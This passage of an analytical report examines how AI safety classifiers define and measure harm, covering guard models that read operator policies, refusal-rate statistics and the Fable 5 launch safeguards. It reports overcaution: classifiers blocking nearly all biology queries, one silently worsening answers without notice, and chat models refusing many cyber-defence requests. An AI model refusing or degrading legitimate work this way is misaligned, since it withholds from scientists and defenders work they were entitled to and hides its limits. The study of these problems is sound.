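The harmless requests that Zhao and colleagues studied come from XSTest, whose labels hardly anyone would dispute. This makes it easier to treat the harmfulness direction as the model's factual reading of a request and the refusal direction as its decision about what to do.

With the strike leaflet, by contrast, a rater has to decide whether an employer's loss counts as harm. That judgment goes into the label, and so into the harmfulness direction, well before any question of refusal arises. Zhao and colleagues' test also mixes expected consequences with ethical judgments. In some versions they asked whether the request encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards, instead of whether it could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction affected the answers similarly. If the direction captured only expected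 consequences, steering should have affected answers to the ethics questions less.

A model can also refuse wrongly for reasons that have little to do with values. If it treats "sever" as harmless but refuses because the sentence resembles ones it learned to refuse, the refusal doesn't reflect anyone's considered view of risk. A model could also refuse a request it treats as harmless because its developer was deliberately cautious, for example by deciding that a bank's chatbot should not discuss medicine at all. In both cases, the activations would show the same split between the harm judgment and the refusal.

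A direction in a model's activations may track what people tend to call harmful without being a standard that the model applies. A historian can likewise identify the books that a censor would have banned without wanting to ban them. Because of its training text, a chat model's activations probably contain information about several conflicting standards of harm.

### Learning directions from people who disagree

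A better experiment would build that conflict into the labels. The ratings from Li and colleagues would be a good starting point, since every rater judged the same prompts, most of them borderline. An experimenter could group the raters by their scores, with those who are strict about drugs and relaxed about sexual content in one group and those with the opposite priorities in another. Grouping them by education or politics would work less well, because these traits predicted little of the variation in scores.

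The experimenter would then compute a harmfulness direction from each group's ratings, using the same prompts, model and token. For each group, the half of the prompts with the highest harm scores would count as harmful, so that differences in overall strictness would not affect the directions. With only 150 prompts, two directions could differ by chance, so the experimenter should also split the raters at random many times and measure how much the resulting directions differ. A model given political personas like those of Civelli and colleagues could label thousands more prompts, but the directions would then reflect the model's imitation of each group.

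The main test would use prompts that were not used to define the directions. If each group's direction predicts that group's labels on these new prompts better than the other direction does, the activations contain both standards. The experimenter could then check which direction better predicts the chat model's own refusals. A close match with the group that is strict about drugs would suggest that training gave the model similar priorities. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a study of six open models. It excludes suicide and self-harm from the examples that define a general refusal direction, then tests whether that direction predicts refusals of people who disclose suicidal thoughts. It also tests whether guidance from clinicians changes the activations, which is another way to vary the standard while keeping the user's message the same.

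To separate facts from values, an experimenter would need two more ratings for each request, one for how likely a named outcome is and one for how bad it would be. The experimenter would choose requests for which the two ratings are unrelated and learn a direction from each. Steering along the likelihood direction should change the model's answer to "How likely is the employer to lose money?" but not to "Would that loss be wrong?". Steering along the other direction should change only the second answer.

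This method may be unable to separate the directions for likelihood and badness. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering models along one dimension of cultural values consistently shifted another. If the two directions can be separated, the experimenter could swap one at a time between matched requests, as Reblitz-Richardson did with moral directions, and see which swap changes the refusals.

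## Classifiers that take a written policy as input

Developers can try to design a classifier that keeps judgments of fact separate from judgments of value, instead of looking for that separation inside a finished model. They put the standard of harm in a part, such as a written policy or a set of weights, that an operator (whoever runs the classifier) can replace without changing the rest.

### What published policies list

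*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects 174 categories of harm from 17 published lists, nine of which belong to deployed systems. The table shows which of eight lists have a category for each of three kinds of harm. AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and ShieldGemma is a guard model from Google.

| Published list | Categories | Specialised advice | Defamation | Elections |
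|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AILuminate | 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's usage policy | 14 | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA's Aegis | 14 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 4 | No | No | No |
| ShieldGemma | 4 | No | No | No |
| Google's filters for Gemini | 4 | No | No | No |

A company can leave a category off its list without approving of the content. Anthropic's ban on misinformation probably covers some defamation, and a cruel lie about a neighbour could count as harassment under OpenAI's list. But a politely worded lie might fall outside OpenAI's 13 categories, while Llama Guard's definition of defamation covers any false statement likely to injure a living person's reputation.

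Some lists can't be compared because their developers published only the category names. Of the 174 categories, 26 have no published definition. WildGuard, for example, doesn't define its category "Material Harm by Misinformation", so an outsider can't check whether a verdict follows the policy.

The definitions also differ in what they describe. Egal and Taskin classified 104 of them as describing what a model writes, 25 as describing what a user intends, and only 15 as describing a user's situation or effects on the user. Some of these decisions are debatable. For example, they classified Aegis's self-harm category as describing what a model writes, although its definition includes "expressions of self-harm intent".

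### One question under two policies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the most paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and it gives the limit printed on the packet. One of Llama Guard's categories is "Responses that contain specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". Read literally, that category covers this answer, so the label is "harmful". OpenAI's moderation list has no category for medical advice. Its closest category is instructions for self-harm, which doesn't cover a safe daily limit, so the label is "benign". Someone could apply both policies with the same beliefs about the user and the drug and still get different labels.

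A small change in a category's definition can matter as much as a missing category. *SalamahBench*, an Arabic safety benchmark by Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), uses the MLCommons categories but defines the specialised advice category as harmful or unqualified advice "lacking proper disclaimers". Under that wording, the chatbot could probably make its answer benign by adding "Ask a pharmacist if you take other medicines". Egal and Taskin quote AILuminate's own definition as "Unacceptable responses concerning specialized advice", which leaves the reader to decide what is acceptable.

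OpenAI's policy is stricter than Llama Guard's in some cases. Suppose the user also writes that they intend to hurt themselves, and the chatbot responds with sympathy and a helpline number. OpenAI's list has a category for speakers who express that intention, so it flags the user's message. Llama Guard's self-harm category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm, which nothing in this exchange does. Because each policy flags something that the other passes, no change of threshold could turn one into the other.

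These labels come from reading the definitions. A trained guard model may depart from its published definitions, which is one reason to give the classifier the policy directly.

### gpt-oss-safeguard reads the operator's policy

To use gpt-oss-safeguard, an operator first writes a policy. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, its software passes the policy to the model as the system message and adds a short instruction on the answer's format. The model then receives the text to judge, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". The operator can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. A pharmacy could add a sentence to its policy permitting standard dose information, while an app for teenagers could forbid it.

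The model still had to learn how to apply a policy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded consistent judgments. The model is based on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which lets OpenAI launch a new model under a strict policy and adjust the policy as it learns more about the risks. Anthropic has to retrain its classifiers when it rewrites their policy.

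OpenAI tested the model by giving it several policies at once and counting a verdict as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. CometAPI's *GPT-OSS-Safeguard* reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller one, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. The larger version's base model scored 32.5%, so the extra training helped. All of these scores are lower than they would be on a single policy. If there were five policies, for instance, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time, assuming independent errors.

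An operator can read the model's written reasoning to see which rule it cites, and object if the model has misinterpreted that rule. But OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the model's safety challenges, so a sensible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its label.

### Qwen3Guard leaves the middle to the operator

An operator using Qwen3Guard only decides whether the middle label, "controversial", counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and doesn't have to write a policy. If the label isn't "safe", Qwen3Guard usually also identifies the kind of harm. For a response, it also indicates whether the chat model refused. A separate version labels a conversation token by token, so an operator can stop a response before the chat model finishes it.

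Choosing a mode means choosing between two fixed cut-offs. An operator can't work out how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for each mode to be the right choice, because the "controversial" label records disagreement between models rather than a range of probabilities. Even if the label did mean a 20% to 70% chance of harm, the two modes would suit few operators. By the threshold rule, strict mode would suit an operator who considers a miss 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and loose mode would suit one who considers it 0.43 times as bad. Neither would suit an operator who considers it 100 times as bad.

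*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing system, objects that a single switch can't handle differences between categories. A bank may care most about leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site may want no political filter. Its system lets the operator choose the categories and a threshold for each request. The objection is fair to Qwen3Guard's two built-in modes, but an operator could partly address it with a few lines of code that count "controversial" as unsafe for self-harm and safe for politics. The operator still couldn't add a harm that isn't on Qwen3Guard's list this way.

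### SafetyAnalyst adds up harms and benefits

SafetyAnalyst, one of the two models that tagged the prompts for *PLURIHARMS*, takes the weighing out of the language model. A language model first lists who could be affected if a chatbot answered the request, and what harmful and beneficial effects might follow. It rates each effect for likelihood, severity and how soon it would happen. A simple formula then combines the ratings using weights that an operator can set by hand or fit to a group's labels. Ignoring timing, a simplified version is

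$$S = \sum_{i \in \text{harms}} w_i\,p_i\,s_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in \text{benefits}} w_j\,p_j\,s_j$$

Here $p$ is the chance of an effect, $s$ is its size and $w$ is the weight on that kind of effect. The request is harmful if $S$ is above zero.

Here is an invented list for the question about paracetamol.

| Possible effect of answering | Kind | Chance | Size | Chance × size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the answer to plan self-harm | Harm | 1% | 100 | 1.0 |
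| The limit is too high for someone with liver disease | Harm | 2% | 50 | 1.0 |
| Someone avoids an accidental overdose | Benefit | 3% | 50 | 1.5 |
| Someone treats their pain properly | Benefit | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |

A pharmacy gives every effect a weight of 1. The score is 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the classifier labels the question benign. A service for teenagers uses the same list but gives self-harm a weight of 2. The score is then 3.0 − 2.5 = +0.5, so the classifier labels the question harmful. Anyone who thinks the teenagers' service is too cautious can dispute the weight of 2.

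The label also depends heavily on the language model. Either of two changes in the model's output would have changed the label, even with the pharmacy's values held the same. If the model had put the chance of self-harm at 2% instead of 1%, the pharmacy's score would have been +0.5 as well. If it had not listed avoiding accidents as a reason to ask about limits, the score would have been +1.0.

Fitting the weights to people's labels brings back some of the confusion between beliefs and values. Suppose the language model's estimate of the chance of self-harm is always half the true chance. The fit will then tend to double the weight on self-harm to compensate, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the raters care twice as much about self-harm as they do. A weight chosen by hand doesn't have this problem, but it will produce the wrong labels as long as the model's estimates are wrong.

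The weights also seem to capture only part of how people's judgments differ. On *PLURIHARMS*, even when fitted to individual raters, SafetyAnalyst predicted their scores much less accurately than GPT-4.1 did from examples.

### Guard models that ignore the policy

A replaceable policy is useful only if replacing it changes the labels. The most obvious failure is a guard model that receives a policy but keeps applying the list it was trained on. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) tested Qwen3Guard by giving it policies from DynaBench, a dataset from *DynaGuard* (2025) of conversations with user-written rules. The 4-billion-parameter version caught 1.87% of the violations, and the 8-billion-parameter version caught 2.25%.

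Many of DynaBench's rules concern the form of a response, such as a rule against emojis, and have nothing to do with Qwen3Guard's list of harms. The result shows that pasting a policy into the prompt doesn't enable every guard model to enforce it. It isn't evidence that Qwen3Guard is a poor safety classifier, because the Qwen team never built it to enforce such rules. YuFeng-XGuard's developers did design it to separate the policy from the perception of risk, but it caught only 22.1% of the violations, and its overall accuracy was 50.1%, no better than random guessing.

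Training on ordinary safety examples can make a model much better at applying one standard of harm but only slightly better at applying another. *DynaGuard* reports that this training raised Qwen3-4B's F1 score from 41.0 to 79.6 on WildGuard's test, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on DynaBench.

Training on examples where the policy changes works better. Feng and colleagues collected records of AI agents at work, such as an agent sending a document, and wrote variants that changed either the policy or the agent's behaviour while keeping the other the same. They trained Qwen3Guard further on 10,939 examples to produce AdaGuard. The 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 89.3% on their own test and from 51.6% to 71.8% on DynaBench.

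However, each model did best on the kind of policy its developers had trained it on. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version beat AdaGuard on DynaBench, scoring 80.1%, but scored 64.1% on the records of agents. An operator whose policy resembles neither set can expect scores nearer the lower figures.

### Deleting a rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a more direct test. They took conversations that broke a rule in a policy and deleted only that rule from the policy, which changes the correct label from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its label to safe in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version did so in only 36%, although its developers had trained it specifically to apply user-written policies.

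DynaGuard seems to have flagged the text because it resembled text it was trained to flag, though it could also have applied one of the remaining rules too broadly. Qwen3-4B's 64% may overstate its performance. Its F1 score under the full policy was only 26.9 out of 100, so it had already missed many of the violations, and a model that misses a violation will usually still call the text safe after the rule is deleted.

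When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three models labeled almost everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6. So the models do depend on having a policy, but they often fail to base the verdict on the relevant rule.

When the researchers rearranged the rules in the policies, DynaGuard's average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while that of GuardReasoner, another guard model, rose by more than six points. The order of the rules carries no meaning in these policies, so it should not affect accuracy, and neither model's values can explain why it did. Reasoning helped here too. Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts 80% of the time without reasoning and 89% of the time with it.

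### Policies that permit what training forbids

Deleting a rule against some content is weaker than explicitly permitting that content. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, used a test called CoSA, in which some policies allow content that guard models normally learn to flag, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. They trained two versions of the same Llama model on WildGuard's data. One gave only a label, and the other learned from a larger model's explanations of the labels to write out its reasoning first.

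| Model | Safety benchmarks (F1) | CoSA (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, which takes no policy | 0.832 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before guard training | 0.774 | 0.822 |
| Trained to give a label | 0.832 | 0.818 |
| Trained to reason, one sentence | 0.841 | 0.837 |
| Trained to reason at length | 0.841 | 0.882 |

Training without reasoning improved scores on ordinary safety benchmarks but did not improve them on unusual policies. Long reasoning added little on the ordinary benchmarks, where one sentence of reasoning worked just as well, but it clearly improved results on CoSA. We would expect this if a model can label familiar cases from what it has already learned but has to use the policy for the others. Adding conversations in which a chatbot must keep to permitted topics raised the CoSA score from 0.862 to 0.909 in a version trained on less data.

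These scores overstate how well the models follow policies. WildGuard's prompt has no place for a policy, yet it scored 0.755, so a classifier can get many of the CoSA cases right without being given the operator's policy. The F1 score also doesn't show whether the remaining errors were permitted texts that the model flagged or forbidden ones that it passed. Only wrongly flagged texts would suggest that the model was still applying old prohibitions despite a permissive policy.

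*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a better measure for classifiers that judge images, and it would also work for text. The measure pairs two policies under which the same image should get different labels, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both labels right. A classifier that ignores the policy scores zero, however well it detects harm in general.

### Long policies, exceptions and invented terms

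Real policies have exceptions, and permissive ones have more of them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can tighten one, for about 29 rules in all. The third uses a similar structure in a fictional framework with made-up concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. Language models wrote the policies and voted on the reference labels, and experts who checked a sample of the labels agreed with over 90% of them.

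The classifier had to name every rule a conversation broke and no others. It either read the whole policy or judged one rule at a time, using parts of the policy already selected as relevant to that rule. The table shows the share of conversations for which its answer was exactly correct.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
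| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

An exact match is a strict requirement when each conversation breaks about six rules. An operator who only needs to know whether to block a message could accept a model that finds five of them. Still, the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is large, and it mostly disappears when gpt-oss-safeguard gets one rule at a time. The model can often apply a rule together with its exceptions, but it can't keep track of 29 rules at once. This is fairly good news for operators, because splitting up the policy only takes more computing time.

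The fictional frameworks are closer to a test of unusual values, and models still do poorly on them when the policy is split up. A classifier could fail these cases either by falling back on familiar ideas of harm or by misunderstanding the new terms, and the benchmark results don't show which happened. Extra reasoning effort helped GPT-5.5 much more on these policies than on separate rules, which suggests that at least some of the difficulty is in working out what the policy means.

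Many of the other mistakes were misreadings. Models matched a keyword regardless of who had said it, and treated claims that the chatbot had quoted or denied as claims it endorsed. They also applied exceptions too readily, when one phrase fit but others did not. For example, a classifier may extend a carefully written exception for nurses asking about doses to anyone who mentions a hospital.

### How much of the judgment is replaceable

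These designs are most useful when people disagree openly about a standard. If a pharmacy and a school want questions about paracetamol handled differently, each can write its own policy, and parents or regulators can read it and object. With a guard model trained on labels, they would have to infer the standard from the model's outputs.

But an operator can only weigh harms that are on the list. The audit by Egal and Taskin found no category for a child who tells a chatbot that someone is hurting them, so a weighted sum of the listed categories leaves that harm out whatever the weights are. Egal and Taskin also sent five invented conversations of this kind to six chat models. None of the 30 responses asked the sort of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six models did recognise the harm when the child asked how to keep a friend's abuse secret, a request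 that resembles the ones safety systems already look for. The missing category may not explain these results, because these were chat models and not guard models, but an operator could easily overlook the same case when writing a policy.

The operator doesn't control the likelihoods either. SafetyAnalyst at least displays them, so a pharmacist who sees "1%" next to self-harm can dispute it. A model like gpt-oss-safeguard may never output a number, so its estimate of who is asking can affect the label without appearing in the policy or the verdict.

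Vague words in a policy are a third way for training to affect the label. If a policy forbids "unacceptable" medical advice, the classifier has to rely on what it learned in training to decide what is acceptable. The operator can reduce this influence by defining the word, for example by permitting any dose printed on a packet. But every definition and exception makes the policy longer and more complicated, and the results from *SafePyramid* suggest that classifiers follow such policies less reliably. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online safety group ROOST, gives advice on wording policies and choosing their length.

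An operator can test how much a policy affects a classifier's labels by running the same borderline requests under three versions of it: one that forbids the answer, one that doesn't mention it and one that explicitly allows it. If the classifier flags the question about paracetamol under the first two versions only, its training determines the label when the policy doesn't cover the request, which the operator may or may not want. If it flags the question under all three, explicit permission doesn't change the label, and rewriting the policy again probably won't be enough.

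## What happened with classifiers in use

The operator of a deployed classifier can easily count how many requests it flags, but it is much harder to count how many it flags wrongly, because real requests arrive without reference labels. Companies therefore tend to publish the number of flags, which readers can easily mistake for the number of errors.

### What a refusal rate counts

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, refused 0.38% of production traffic, the requests that customers send. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.05% for a later version. They ran it on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which normally means that engineers record a system's outputs without acting on them.

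The rate is the number of flagged requests divided by the number of all requests, so it includes correct flags as well as false positives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, instead describes both figures as refusals of harmless queries. The two descriptions give similar numbers because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a fifth of the 500 flags were correct, for example, the false positive rate would be 0.04% instead of 0.05%. But the refusal rate doesn't show what fraction of the flags were correct.

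The summary calls the change from 0.38% to 0.05% a drop of 87%. Cunningham and colleagues also give a refusal rate of 0.073% for their own version of the 2025 design, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer requests than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%. Differences in traffic or thresholds could explain part of this. The researchers set several of these thresholds to produce a chosen refusal rate on WildChat, so a low rate in production partly reflects that choice.

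An average refusal rate over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a chemist, and a classifier refuses half of the chemists' requests and nobody else's. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, but chemists would find the system almost useless. Cunningham and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in a probe, which flagged benign scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

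### Claude Fable 5 at launch

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, a large share of the requests its classifiers flagged came from scientists. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had extra classifiers, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, went to selected partners. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects for the extra classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice.

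According to the launch post, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, although most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back for the time being. Anthropic later wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". The subject of a request therefore almost determined its label. Cunningham and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that also first checks whether a text is about biology, but in that system a positive result only leads to a closer check by a classifier that uses more compute.

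Complaints followed within hours. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. ilSoftware.it, an Italian technology site, reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. It cites such cases as evidence against Anthropic's claim that fewer than 5% of sessions would involve a fallback.

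The claim that under 5% of sessions fall back and the complaints can both be right. If 3% of sessions are about biology and all of them fall back, and another 1% fall back for other reasons, then 96% of sessions have no fallback, but biologists still can't use Fable 5 for their work. A session also counts only once, however many of its requests fall back, so the figure of under 5% isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which counts single requests.

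Anthropic called the safeguards stricter than ideal in its launch post, and later cited users' complaints as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. It also began keeping 30 days of traffic for all models of this class to find both attacks and false positives, which somewhat reduced users' privacy.

The decision rested on both facts and values. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. The company also judged it better to frustrate many legitimate users than to risk a catastrophe, and better to release the model with broad blocks than to delay it by weeks or months. People who accept the test results could still reject either judgment. The early release greatly helped programmers but did little for biologists.

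The label also depended on which model would answer. Anthropic allowed Opus 4.8 to handle most of the biology requests that Fable 5 could not, because a more capable model's answer could be more useful to an attacker. A benchmark that gives each prompt one fixed label cannot represent this difference. The consequences of a flag also depended on how the user reached the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's apps switched models automatically, but its programming interface returned only a reason for the block unless the developer had turned on the fallback. A false positive could therefore leave some users with a weaker answer and others with no answer.

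### Limits on AI development, and a stricter cyber classifier

The Fable 5 system card also describes a classifier missing from the launch post's list. It is meant to detect requests about developing frontier language models, such as work on pretraining pipelines, systems for training across many machines, or specialised chip design. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards, though it is unsure how serious this risk is.

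At first, users got no notice when this classifier affected their answers. ilSoftware.it reports that the classifier made the answers worse instead of passing the request to another model. After protests, Anthropic admitted that it had underestimated the need for transparency. The card's changelog entry for 11 June, two days after the launch, records a switch to the same kind of fallback that the other classifiers used.

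Hidden limits make errors very hard to count. Users can object that a request was harmless if they learn it has fallen back, but if they only get a poor answer, they may conclude that the model is bad at the task. Anyone comparing Fable 5 with other models on such tasks would also have measured the classifier's effect without knowing it.

What counts as harm is also more open to dispute here than with biological weapons. Building a language model doesn't injure anyone directly, and whether it is harmful depends on contested views about how fast AI should advance and who should develop it. The system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading and adds that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks Anthropic's terms of service. Flagging such a request could protect the public from a dangerous race or Anthropic from a rival, and the label would be the same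 either way.

The cybersecurity classifier also changed in June, after outside pressure. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

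Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it regarded the work as routine defence. It still trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, and acknowledged that this would flag more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Apparently Anthropic moved the boundary between harmful and benign without changing its view of how dangerous these requests were.

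### What the 85% cut in August can show

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses. It had also consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, but now to the newer Opus 5.

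Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the update as a loosening, while Anthropic calls it an improvement in the title of its own post. A loosening suggests that the drop came from a higher threshold, while an improvement suggests that it came from higher sensitivity. Anthropic claims some of each. Its diagram shows the classifier's boundary moving towards the harmful end, and according to the caption, the classifier has also become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones.

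Either explanation could produce an 85% drop. Suppose a test has 10,000 biology requests, of which the new policy allows 9,000 and forbids 1,000, and the launch classifier flags 9,500. An 85% cut leaves 1,425 flags. The table shows two hypothetical updates that would both have this result.

| Classifier | Allowed requests flagged | Forbidden requests flagged | Forbidden requests missed | Sensitivity |
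|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 8,505 | 995 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Only the threshold moved | 1,017 | 408 | 592 | 0.98 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 435 | 990 | 10 | 3.99 |

The total number of flags alone is not enough to tell whether the new classifier missed 10 forbidden requests or 592. Anthropic says it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but the post gives no miss rate for either version. Because the company retrained the classifier on more detailed examples, it probably became better at telling requests apart, but the published figures don't show by how much.

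The policy change also complicates the comparison. At launch, Anthropic intended to block almost all biology, so flagging a student's question about cells was intended then but is a mistake under the rewritten policy. A classifier that followed both policies perfectly would also have produced far fewer fallbacks in August than in June, with no change in its ability or threshold.

Anthropic could distinguish between these explanations by running both classifiers on the same requests and publishing the share of allowed, dual-use and harmful requests that each one flags. It has published similar rates for its chat models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor released on 1 September, compares several models' behavior with and without the system prompt of Claude.ai, the company's consumer website. The table shows the results for two of these models. The last two columns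 are calculated with signal detection theory formulas, counting every harmless response to a harmful request as a flag.

| Model and setting | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Benign requests refused | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% | 4.9 | +0.67 |
| Opus 5, Claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% | 4.8 | +0.21 |
| Sonnet 5, no system prompt | 96.67% | 0.59% | 4.4 | +0.34 |
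| Sonnet 5, Claude.ai | 99.20% | 1.54% | 4.6 | −0.12 |

In both models, the system prompt lowered the criterion substantially but hardly changed the sensitivity, so it seems to have mainly made the models more cautious. Anyone with the miss rate and false positive rate for each version of the biology classifier could do the same calculation for the August update.

### What counts as a false positive

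Anthropic describes the August update as a reduction in false positives, but it has used that term in more than one sense. The August post counts flags in the "safety margin" as false positives. This margin is a band of requests that are very likely benign but that Anthropic blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company says it deliberately sets its classifiers to flag these requests and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

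The Fable 5.1 system card instead defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, this excludes requests blocked as part of the safety margin, because Anthropic intends to block them. Users might prefer the simpler test of whether the person asking had a legitimate purpose. The next table applies these definitions to three invented requests.

| Flagged request | False positive if the safety margin counts | False positive if only unintended flags count | False positive if the user's purpose decides |
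|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks about lab results and Anthropic blocks the topic out of caution | Yes | No | Yes |
| A vaccine researcher asks how to grow a dangerous virus | No | No | Yes |
| A novelist asks about a computer virus and the biology classifier flags it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Blocking the vaccine researcher is not an error under either of Anthropic's definitions, because the company blocks dual-use biology by design. There is a reasonable case for counting this way. If the classifier applied the policy correctly, more training won't help the researcher, and only a new policy or special access will. But the false positive rate could then fall to zero while Fable 5 still blocked requests from every virologist. The August post concedes that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

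Cybersecurity has the same difficulty. In July, Anthropic published a framework that sorts requests in this field into four categories:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, an authorised attack to test a system's defences | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
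| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing a known vulnerability | Allow, apart from mistakes and the safety margin |

Under the framework, whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, which the text of a request often doesn't reveal. The category can also depend on other companies' models. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and low-risk if they could. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk because a competitor has released a better model, even though the request, the user and Anthropic's values haven't changed.

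These categories affect how to read the results for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's announcement claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before, partly because the model may now look for software vulnerabilities. Some of that work had been in Fable 5's safety margin, but Anthropic had blocked the rest by design, so permitting the rest can't reduce the number of unintended flags. The flags on work blocked by design count as false positives only if we judge the old classifier by the new policy.

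The new policy also lets Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Many security professionals will find this inconvenient. According to the system card, attackers more often work with compiled programs because they lack the source code. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program, but blocks them anyway. It judges that attackers would benefit more than these users, so by its definition, flagging an innocent user is again not an error.

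Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers had 100% recall on its test of harmful cybersecurity requests, but the test counts high-risk dual use as harmful. Blocking a penetration tester who has a client's written permission would therefore count as a success. To measure false alarms, the company had a language model decide which real sessions from older models were "purely defensive". A session in which a defender tried out an exploit to check a repair might not qualify, and blocking it would then not count as a false alarm.

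The over-refusal rates in the same card are also easy to misread, because Anthropic measured them without the extra classifiers it uses in production. Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of benign requests about sensitive subjects on Claude.ai, and none through the API without a system prompt. These rates cover only refusals by the chat model itself and exclude all fallbacks.

### Requests from a cyber defence competition

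In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) reports that a team at the data company Scale analysed 2,390 real interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition protect live systems while professional security testers attack them. Companies rarely know why someone sent a request, but all of these requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake about that user, and the researchers didn't need raters to identify the mistakes.

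Chat models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, though the share varied greatly between tasks. The table shows the share alongside the closest category in Anthropic's July framework, which came later and did not govern these refusals.

| Task | Refused | Closest category in Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening (closing gaps before an attacker can use them) | 43.8% | Benign |
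| Malware analysis | 34.3% | Benign |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | Low-risk or high-risk dual use |
| Incident response | 18.9% | Benign |
| Log analysis | 0% | Benign |

The refusals don't match the framework's ranking of tasks by danger. Another company could reasonably rank the tasks differently, but it's hard to think of a policy that would rank hardening a system as more dangerous than searching it for weaknesses. Misreading is therefore a more plausible explanation for the refusals than unusual values, at least for hardening.

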